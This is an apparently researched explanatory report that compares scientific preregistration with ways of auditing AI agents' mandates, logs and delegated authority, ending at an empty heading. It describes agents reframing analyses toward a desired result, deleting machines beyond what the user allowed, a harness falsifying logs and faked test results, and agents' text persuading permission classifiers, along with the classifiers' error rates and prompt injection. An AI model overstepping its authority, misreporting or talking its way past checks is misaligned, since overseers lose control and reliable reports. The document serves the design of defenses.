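The wording of a request can affect an AI agent's response as much as the request's purpose does. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a study by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. The agents did search through alternative analyses when the request presented this as a way to report uncertainty.

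Sometimes only the conclusion changes. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to choose, from several defensible approaches, the one whose result best matched a hypothesis. Neither agent's estimates changed much, but Claude Code's verdicts shifted. This is close to relabeling, because the agent reports its numbers correctly but misrepresents what they support.

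Balani and Panda found a similar pattern when they gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instructions. With neutral instructions, the model described a genuine effect correctly in all 30 runs. When they told it to be brutally critical, it cast unwarranted doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 runs, according to another model that judged the reports. An overseer who asks an agent to make the case for or against an action may therefore get an answer shaped by the request.

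Researchers who study agents also make choices that can change their results. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgment. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, language models seemed to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Vaccaro recommends that researchers preregister such experiments and disclose how many prompts and models they tried first.

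## How well has preregistration exposed changed plans?

Preregistration has exposed many changed plans, but usually only after someone outside the study compared the plan with the published paper. Researchers often did not mention their changes, and most reviewers left no sign of having looked for them. A company that keeps good logs of its agents' instructions could have the same problem if nobody compares the logs with what the agents did.

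### What a preregistration contains

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan that researchers must record before they see the data, so that others can check their paper against it. The plan must give a research question or hypothesis, the variables and how the researchers will measure them, the number of participants, the procedure and the statistical analysis. A third party must hold it in a permanent, read-only, time-stamped and public record, and readers must be able to tell which document is the final plan.

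Medical researchers adopted preregistration before psychologists did. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. OSF Registries, which researchers in many fields use, has more than 100,000.

In an ordinary preregistration, researchers file the plan themselves and nobody has to read it. In a registered report, reviewers examine the plan before the study begins, and if they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results are. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers then check the completed paper to see that the hypotheses match the approved ones, that the researchers followed the registered procedures precisely, and that any added analyses are justified.

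### Do results change when researchers commit first?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. On the primary outcome, the main measure by which investigators judge a treatment, 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

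Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have reported success.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, because other changes might explain it. They could not rule out that better routine care had left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had also become more directly involved in running its trials. A shift from placebos to effective drugs as the comparison is an unlikely explanation, since the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).

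Another reason for caution is that investigators probably registered many of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list after the trials had begun. Eighteen of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. A late registration could still fix the primary outcome before anyone analyzed the results, but it did not commit investigators to that outcome from the start.

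*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) found an even larger gap in psychology. It compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is too high to be an honest success rate. Researchers commonly design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If a share q of the hypotheses is true, and false ones give positive results 5% of the time, the expected share of positive results is 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 80% when every hypothesis is true. A rate of 44% would mean about half the hypotheses were true.

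This does not show how much of the gap comes from researchers keeping to their plans. A registered report also guarantees publication, so disappointing results are published that might otherwise not have been. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the format reduces this publication bias, the number of false positives, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses.

Ordinary preregistration seems to make less difference. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024, 201 of them preregistered. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of preregistered papers and 57% of the others. Bennett and colleagues call the difference negligible, although the hypotheses failed outright in 28% of preregistered papers and 15% of the others. They suggest that preregistration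 may have little effect because researchers do not follow their plans.

### How often do papers depart from their plans?

Auditors in several fields have checked how well preregistration exposes changed plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared the outcomes in each paper with those the investigators had specified before the trial began. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors openly declared the change.

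Claesen and colleagues audited articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between 2015 and 2017. Bennett and colleagues compared the hypotheses in sports science papers with those in the papers' preregistered plans.

| Audit | Studies compared | Departed from the plan | Disclosed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldacre and colleagues | 67 medical trials | 58 (87%), counting only undeclared changes | Authors declared 14% of the outcomes they added |
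| Claesen and colleagues | 27 psychology studies | 25 (93%) | 1 of the 25 disclosed every deviation, and 9 disclosed none |
| Bennett and colleagues | 134 sports science papers | 93 (69%) had a different hypothesis in the plan, or none | Not measured |

These rates are not directly comparable because the auditors counted different things. One undeclared secondary outcome was enough to count a medical trial among the 58, and the average trial had specified about 12 secondary outcomes. Authors reported primary outcomes correctly more often, 76% of the time. But they also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial.

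Many deviations are harmless. In one psychology study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. Undisclosed changes more often concerned the statistical analysis (13 of the 27 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12). These choices can alter a result, but Claesen and colleagues stress that a deviation is not evidence of manipulation. Some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion, and others had left out a detail they thought too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address.

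It is unclear whether researchers are getting better at preregistration. Claesen and colleagues cite an audit by Heirene and colleagues of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020. It found undisclosed deviations in 65% of them, but the plans became more specific over the period and researchers followed them more closely. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found no such improvement in a sample of 300 studies, where undisclosed deviations were frequent. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the papers checked against their plans were free of undisclosed deviations.

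### How did journals and authors respond?

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials. The journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all of theirs online. Only one trial received a formal correction to its outcomes.

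Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. That comparison took the auditors between one and seven hours per trial. The editors also said they lacked space for every planned outcome, though papers in their journal added an average of 2.9 undeclared outcomes each.

The same editors told journalists that the audit of one hepatitis C trial contained six errors. Goldacre and colleagues checked and found the editors were wrong on all six. For example, the investigators had planned to measure the virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the paper reported a measurement taken four weeks after treatment began. The editors treated the two as the same. An agent's report can create similar confusion if it describes a different action in the mandate's wording.

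Editors at *Annals* objected that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be unsuitable. This is true, but the reporting guidelines the auditors used allow such changes if the authors disclose and explain them. The editors also posted warnings under most of the letters, advising readers not to rely on the audit. After that, none of the trial authors replied to the concerns. In *The Lancet*, authors usually replied, but most misunderstood what correct reporting required.

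Goldacre and colleagues point out that the editors had a conflict of interest, because the letters challenged their own decisions to publish. An overseer who approved an agent's action has a similar conflict.

Responses from the people being audited made the audits more accurate. Claesen and colleagues sent their findings to the authors they had audited and changed 14 of 162 judgments after reading the replies, mostly in the authors' favor. Goldacre and colleagues published all their data, and feedback exposed two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Someone checking an agent's work should likewise hear the overseer's response before reaching a verdict, but should not let the overseer decide whether the verdict is published.

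### How can a preregistration fail?

A vague plan is hard to violate. Claesen and colleagues excluded seven plans because they lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. They counted a study as compliant when they could not tell whether it had deviated, which made vague plans look better than precise ones. In one case, the researchers had listed possible predictors without specifying which they would use, and Claesen and colleagues counted the more definite model in the published paper as following the plan. A useful plan therefore has to be specific enough, like a list of three machine names, for a stranger to identify an action that would break it.

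Researchers can also register too late. In 2005, a committee of medical journal editors began requiring, as a condition of publication, that trials be registered before the first participant enrolled. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* found that, more than ten years later, investigators still missed this deadline for one in four trials without industry sponsors. Among industry-sponsored trials, 5.0% were registered late and 2.8% were not registered at all. A late registration still has a genuine date, so readers who don't know when the study began can mistake it for a prior commitment. For an agent, both the record and the action need dates from a source that neither the agent nor its overseer can alter.

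Researchers can also have several plans for a study and show only one. Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes for one trial, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. Anyone defending the paper could choose the set that best matched it.

A single registration can have many versions. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* reports that, in 122 trials of drugs for COVID-19, investigators changed the primary outcome between the first and last registry versions in 71% of trials, but between the last version and the paper in only 7%. A reader who compared the paper with only the latest version would miss most of the changes. Some investigators may have had good reasons to revise the outcome before they saw any results, but readers can't judge this without the earlier versions and their dates.

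The remedy is to keep every version and set a rule in advance for which one counts. Goldacre and colleagues used the last version from before the trial began. The equivalent for an agent is the version of its mandate in force at t0.

Finally, preregistration can expose a changed plan only if someone reads the original. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examined the published reviews of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS family of journals. At least one editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration for 43% of the articles, but the reviews showed that someone had opened it for only 14% and explicitly compared it with the paper for 10%. The true rates of checking may be somewhat higher, since a reviewer who found no discrepancy might not have mentioned it.

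Readers sometimes discover departures from a registered plan after publication. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper whose abstract called the study "pre-registered", although its statistical evidence did not come from the registered plan. Outside readers could discover this because the plan was public. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins describes a paper on research practices meant to make findings more replicable. The paper's plan did not mention the comparison behind its central claim, and the reviewers apparently did not notice.

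In both cases, preregistration made the paper seem more trustworthy before anyone had checked the plan. A company that commits its agents to written mandates should therefore have someone other than the agent or its overseer compare the mandate with what the agent did, before anyone relies on the agent's report.

Software could reduce the work of comparing registrations with papers. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models to help reviewers do this. The paper notes that authors may be unaware of some of their own deviations, because checking is as laborious for them as for anyone else.

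### Does preregistration make a theory or a test better?

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is preregistration worthwhile?* that it does not improve a theory or the test of it. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the prediction follows from the theory, and recording the prediction in advance does not strengthen that connection. For example, a researcher could preregister a guess that people born on Tuesdays are taller and test it as planned, but a positive result would not support any theory because none predicted it.

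Haeffel (2022) argues that open-science reforms have made psychology more transparent and its results more replicable, but that psychologists still rarely put theories through critical tests and then revise or abandon those that fail. Haeffel nevertheless suggests that registered reports might help.

In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) gives preregistration the narrower purpose of letting readers judge how severely a claim was tested. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. One planned test is much more severe than the best of 20 tests picked afterwards, but both could produce the same p-value, so readers need the plan to know which one was run.

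Severity also helps readers decide which deviations matter. Scienceverse, which describes automated checks of scientific papers, cites later work by Lakens and recommends that researchers assess whether a change in sample size affects the test's severity. Testing 81 children instead of 80 hardly affects it, but excluding children after seeing their answers could make it much easier for a false claim to pass.

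Lakens's reply is convincing within its scope, but he concedes that preregistration cannot make a poor question good. Likewise, recording a mandate does not make it wiser. An instruction to delete every machine that has been idle for a day is foolish even when recorded, but the record lets a reviewer catch relabeling.

### Preregistering experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro offers a template for preregistering experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. It asks researchers to record the exact model version, its settings and the full wording of every prompt, and to specify how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another model will score the answers, they must specify its version and instructions too. Without these details, researchers could change the prompt or discard inconvenient answers until they got the result they wanted.

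Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary. The expense of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try, while a researcher studying AI agents can try hundreds and publish one. Another objection is that researchers could publish their code instead, but the code reproduces only the final version of the experiment and does not reveal the abandoned ones.

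The low cost of experiments also makes it easy to cheat, since a researcher could run one in the morning, see the result and preregister it in the afternoon. In Vaccaro's template, researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data, but Vaccaro acknowledges that this does not guarantee honesty. Researchers could avoid the problem by committing to test a model its developer has not yet released, since nobody outside the developer could already have run the experiment.

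AI agents can also carry out preregistered research. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up a series of studies under a human author's direction. The paper discloses several departures from the plan, including a spending safeguard narrower than the registered one, and identifies comparisons that the plan had not included. This shows that an agent's work can include a list of deviations, but not that the list is complete. No human rated or adjudicated anything in the studies, and the paper warns that its reviewer, also a language model, may have missed an unknown share of the errors.

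One error in those studies got past every automated check. Language models were supposed to review certain programs under different conditions, but in 384 readings they received the wrong program. The checks tested whether the code was the same in every condition, and they passed because every condition contained the same wrong program. A check on an agent's commitments could fail in a similar way. If the agent wrote "machine 6" into the plan and then deleted machine 6, the action would match the plan even though the user had never allowed the deletion.

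## What must be recorded before an action, and by whom?

A record can predate an action and match it without showing that the principal allowed it. A commitment needs six properties to expose relabeling. For each property, the table gives a false label that could go undetected if that property were missing. The examples are invented variants of the case where a user allowed an agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3.

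| The commitment must | A relabeling that succeeds otherwise |
|---|---|
| Come before the action | The agent deletes machine 6, then writes a plan that includes it. |
| Resist unnoticed changes | The overseer edits the saved instruction to read "1, 2, 3 and 6". |
| Be specific | The instruction was "clean up old machines", and the overseer decides afterwards that machine 6 was old. |
| Draw its authority from the principal | Before acting, the agent notes that its scope is "machines 1 to 7", and later cites the note as its mandate. |
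| Cover every way of acting | The log covers only the deletion command. The agent wipes machine 6 with a script and reports that every logged deletion had approval. |
| Face an independent comparison | The record plainly excludes machine 6, but only the overseer compares it with the action, and reports a match. |

### Fixing the wording and the date

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a fingerprint. A reviewer who holds the fingerprint of an instruction can therefore check whether a later copy matches the original.

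A company can use this to commit to an instruction without revealing it. Let m be the instruction and s a long random number. Before the agent starts, the company computes c = H(s ‖ m), where ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and gives c to an outside party. After the action, the company reveals s and m, and the reviewer checks that they produce c. An instruction that also listed machine 6 would produce a different fingerprint. Because outsiders don't know s, they can't discover the instruction early by hashing likely ones until one matches. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed instructions to agents, uses such commitments so that an auditor can see personal data later without the log having to hold it in bulk.

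The company could still make several commitments and open only the convenient one, much as researchers can register several plans for one study. The outside party should therefore accept one commitment per task and keep a dated record of any replacement.

It should also issue a timestamp, a signed statement that it received c at a particular time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that this kind of evidence proves that a record existed in a particular form at or before that time. It doesn't prove that the record is true, and a timestamp from after the action doesn't show whether the record was written before the action. Signing an old log has the same weakness. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later signature cannot show that nobody altered the log before signing it.

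For a log with many entries, software can link the fingerprints into a chain. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, its fingerprint is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), which depends on every entry before it. Anyone who edits, removes or reorders old entries changes the fingerprints that follow. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that checking such a chain exposed tampering in all 500 trials, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering. However, the simulated tamperer lacked the secret key needed to compute valid fingerprints, and an overseer who runs the log may well have that key.

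### An approval inserted after the action

Suppose the agent deletes machine 6 at 10:04. The overseer notices at 11:30 and adds an approval to the log, dated 10:02.

| Position | Time written in the entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | User: delete machines 1, 2 and 3 | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| 2 | 10:01 | Agent: cannot find machines 1, 2 and 3 | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| 3 | 10:04 | Agent: deleted machine 6 | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |
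| 4 | 10:02 | User: approved deleting machine 6 | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄) |

Here h₀ is a fixed starting value. Anyone who recomputes the four fingerprints will find that they match, because h₄ is the correct fingerprint for the fourth entry as the overseer wrote it. The chain protects the text "10:02" against later changes, but checking the chain does not show whether the time was correct when the overseer typed it.

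The approval's position after the deletion suggests that it came late, but the overseer can blame messages arriving out of order, which often happens when a log combines messages from several programs. The overseer can also place the approval third and the deletion fourth, then recompute the last two fingerprints to produce a chain as valid as the original.

Now suppose the logging software had sent h₃ to an outside timestamping service, which received it at 10:05. The service needs to keep only the fingerprint and the time. If the overseer appended the approval, the first three entries still produce h₃ and the approval is not among them, so the reviewer can conclude that it was not in the log when the software logged the deletion. If the overseer rebuilt the chain, the first three entries no longer produce h₃, which shows that somebody rewrote the log.

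With either result, the user could still have approved the deletion aloud at 10:02. A company can avoid arguing about this by adopting a rule that an approval counts as prior only if the outside service received its fingerprint before the action. The company would record any other approval as ratification.

The timestamps must also be frequent. If the logging software had sent its first fingerprint at noon, the overseer could have rebuilt the log at 11:30 without being detected. The agent could also delete machine 6, get approval, and then log the approval first. To prevent this, the software that carries out commands must refuse each one until its approval is on record.

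*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that combines several of these safeguards. Its verifier checks that the user approved the action beforehand and that the approval covered the exact session, tool and input. The system also periodically places fingerprints of the log on a blockchain, a shared public record that is hard for any one party to rewrite. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that writes its evidence before an action takes effect, but acknowledges that the system cannot detect a compromised logger, because it uses neither outside witnesses nor public records.

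### Who approved what?

A trustworthy date is of little use if nobody can tell what the approval covered. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of a log entry reading "Alice approved", which does not show which document, which way of carrying out the action or which version of the rules Alice had in mind. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they run, requires a signed receipt for each action. The receipt lists the tool and its exact inputs, the person the agent acted for, the rule that applied and, if someone approved the action, who approved it and when.

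Vague approvals mislead automated checkers too. Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its permission classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence" that did not cover the command. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the project's saved history.

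*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show why the source of the approval also matters. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its written policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance, through an authorization server that the agent does not control. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone apparently clicks "confirm" in the chat window, but the server has no matching approval.

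Zhao concludes that this email violates the policy, provided the server's log is complete. The click shows only that the agent's own interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. Zhao calls the case of another email undecidable because the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour and the approval may have existed. A reviewer should treat a missing record as neither permission nor proof of overreach.

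Under this policy, a person can approve several documents for one recipient at once, as long as the approval lists each document. This avoids a separate prompt for every email, which matters because people who face many prompts stop reading them.

Some designs show when a commitment was made but not whether it was authorized. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes that each agent sign a policy describing the limits on its behavior and place the policy's fingerprint on a blockchain before starting work. If the agent wrote "may delete idle machines" in that policy, the blockchain would not show that the user never gave that permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which software looks up the agent's authority in the same record the organization uses to govern its employees.

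### Why the agent's own log is not enough

A log can't show an action that was never recorded. Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose an agent takes only permitted actions, and the agent and the team that runs it write the entire log. The log could be the same if the agent had also taken one forbidden action and left it out. A reviewer who reads only that log can't tell which happened, and so can't conclude that every action had permission. Signatures and chains don't help, because omitting an action leaves the existing fingerprints unchanged.

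Proving a violation is easier, because it is enough to show that one action certainly happened and that a complete list of approvals does not include it. *Mandato* asserts that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator, but according to Zhao's argument, this is true only if no action can bypass the component that writes the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on real coding agents in *Hearsay*. The harness, the program that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls, usually also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log while running. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had not written in another 14. The harness's chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

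They also kept a second log outside the harness, recording its traffic with the model and the processes it started. A public service timestamped this log. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Careful reading did not reliably detect altered logs. In a separate set of 115 altered logs, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations and a panel of people noticed 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

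The second log has to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, a harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed, so the log of messages to and from the model also contained the false result. The record of processes still revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred.

A log can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs without any interference from the researchers. It had rejected those calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. The experiments used short tasks, and the comparison tested whether the log matched events, not whether anyone had authorized them.

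### Which published designs have been tested?

Nian and colleagues list what a reviewer needs to reach a defensible verdict, including the action, its context, the applicable rule and the people or programs responsible. They grade a log's protection as 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). Even level 3 does not rule out an approval inserted after the action if the company that keeps the log also holds the signing key, since it could rebuild the log and sign it again. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares designs by who holds this key and proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign the receipt.

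*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint converts each proposed action into a standard form, checks it against the current policy and records the decision in a hash chain. If the policy allows the action, the checkpoint issues a permit for that exact action, and the tool will not run without one. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds the same requirement into a programming language whose programs can propose actions but not carry them out. Computer-checked proofs show that no program in this language can affect the outside world without a recorded decision to allow it. The proofs do not cover an agent that can also run ordinary programs.

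In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) focus on what the principal records. The user signs a digital token that identifies the agent, its permissions and when they expire, and outside services check the token before granting access. Users could describe the limits in plain language, such as access to one project's folders but not its financial folders. A language model would turn this description into precise rules for the user to review. The review is essential because without it the model would define the agent's mandate.

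Signed purchase mandates apply a similar idea to shopping. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol. If the user is present, the merchant signs the final cart and the user approves it on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate contains the cart's fingerprint, so nobody can attach it to a different cart.

If the user will be away, they first approve an open mandate, which sets limits on the purchase and names the agent's public key (a code that others use to verify its signatures). The agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular cart. The merchant and the payment provider check that the cart falls within the user's limits and then issue receipts. The protocol therefore has most of the six properties for purchases made through it, including comparison by parties other than the agent.

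| Design | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | A check before each tool call blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. | A complete audit of one system |
| Fatmi | On one computer, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got past the checkpoint. | Use across several agents or organizations |
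| South and colleagues | No experiments | Signed tokens and the translation of plain language into rules |
| Google's protocol, as studied by Aviv and colleagues | Attacks on a purpose-built test system | A complete public deployment, since none was available |

These results are better evidence for the engineering than for the detection of relabeling. Nian and colleagues used tools they had developed themselves. Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test, but a checkpoint that nothing can bypass should have stopped those too.

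Aviv and colleagues found that valid signatures do not guarantee a purchase the user wanted, because someone can manipulate the information an agent sees before it signs. A loose mandate can cause problems even without manipulation. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) gives "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10" as an example of a goal that a user might sign under the protocol. If an agent bought the shoes at three times the usual price, it could truthfully cite the signed goal, which sets no maximum price.

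### How authority gets lost between agents

Agents often delegate work to other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so its tasks "look fully authorized". Suppose the user allows the deletion of machines 1, 2 and 3, but the main agent tells a sub-agent to delete 5, 6 and 7, and it does. The sub-agent's log accurately records a specific prior instruction and a matching action, even though no person allowed the deletions.

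Anthropic checks the task when the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, while it is still recognizable as the main agent's own choice. Its classifier checks the sub-agent's actions again before the results go back to the main agent, but it can then only add a warning.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. A tool may correctly identify the program calling it and still have no link to what the user authorized, especially if the main agent summarized the user's request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that a reviewer be able to trace the authority at every step to permission granted by a human. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) offers one way to do this. Each sub-agent's log entry identifies the agent that made the request, includes the fingerprint of the matching entry in that agent's log, and records how much authority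 it passed on. A reviewer could follow these links from the deletion of machine 6 back to the user's message.

The links show where an instruction came from, but someone must also check that no agent passed on more authority than it had. If M₀ is the set of actions the user allowed, M₁ the set the main agent may take, and M₂ the set it passes to the sub-agent, then M₂ must be a subset of M₁, and M₁ a subset of M₀. In the example, M₂ includes acting on machine 6, but M₀ does not. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that existing systems can record a chain of delegation without narrowing the authority at each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at every handover and checking permission again before each privileged action, instead of accepting another agent's message as proof of permission.

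Current systems rarely support this. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth, the standard that lets one online service use a person's account on another, assumes a single step of delegation. The paper found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain. The system that Nian and colleagues tested recorded which program carried out each action but only part of the chain behind it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on personal assistants, found no demonstrated control that reliably prevents invalid authorization from leading to consequential actions.

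### What a perfect log cannot settle

Even a complete log, with outside timestamps and every instruction traced to a person, cannot settle what a vague instruction authorized. If the user wrote "clean up the old test machines", the log can prove who wrote those words and when, but not that the instruction covered machine 6.

The published designs mostly don't address this question. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can check mechanically, such as whether a tool had prior approval. Fatmi excludes the question of whether an action matches anyone's intention. According to Zhao, no record can establish what an approver understood or whether an action complied with rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

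A good log still narrows the dispute. The overseer can argue about what "old" meant, but can't claim that the message named machine 6 or that a second approval came before the deletion. Someone other than the overseer has to decide whether the user's words covered the machine, preferably before learning whether the machine held anything valuable.

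## Should the checker read the agent's reasons?

A company can use a permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes before it runs. By then the agent may have written a long justification for the action. Hiding this text from the classifier prevents the agent from talking it into allowing the action, but it also removes evidence, because agents that intend to cheat sometimes write down that they plan to. Anthropic's classifier caught more overreach without the agent's text, while OpenAI's monitors did much better when they could read the agent's reasoning. These results are compatible because Anthropic was checking permission and OpenAI was mostly looking for hidden influences and misconduct.

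### What Claude Code's classifier sees

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a permission classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Some actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files, skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results.

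In the virtual-machine case, the classifier would see the request to delete machines 1, 2 and 3 and the command to delete machine 6, but not a remark from the agent that the user wanted unused machines cleared. Anthropic removes such remarks so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes tool results mainly to prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to hijack a model that reads it.

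The classifier checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then the user's request. By default, it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, so it should treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not as permission to make changes. It should also block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, since these may belong to a different task.

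The check has two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a slower stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The agent learns why the classifier blocked an action and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

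### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published two error rates for each version of the check. It measured the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable actions that the check blocks, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured the false-negative rate, the share of actions the check should block that it allows, on 52 real cases of overreach.

| Check | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
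|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage can release an action that the fast stage flagged, but it never examines one that the fast stage allowed. Adding it can therefore only reduce false positives and increase false negatives. These figures imply that it released about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the overreaches that the fast stage had caught. The trade-off is reasonable because developers would probably not tolerate a check that blocked one acceptable action in 12, but the slower stage let through about five more of the 52 overreaches.

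A sample of 52 is small enough to be consistent with an actual false-negative rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so it left out overreaches that nobody noticed. These may be the hardest to distinguish from permitted work.

If we accept the figures anyway, passing the classifier is moderate evidence of permission. An acceptable action is about 5.9 times as likely as an overreach to pass (0.996/0.17), while the same ratio for a person's click was 1.16 in Anthropic's experiment with hired testers. If only one action in 1,000 were an overreach, most blocks would be mistaken. The classifier would correctly block about 8 in every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40, so a company should review blocks before counting them as overreaches.

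In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier took a loose request as consent, as in the "Clean up the PR" case. It might also rely on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Hiding the agent's excuses does not solve this problem, because the classifier can find its own justification in the user's messages, much as an overseer can search a mandate for a clause that fits.

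The classifier did better on the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its August 2026 experiment. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Unlike the testers, it did not get worse over long sessions. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to catch than a routine command aimed at the wrong target.

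### What happens when the request is ambiguous?

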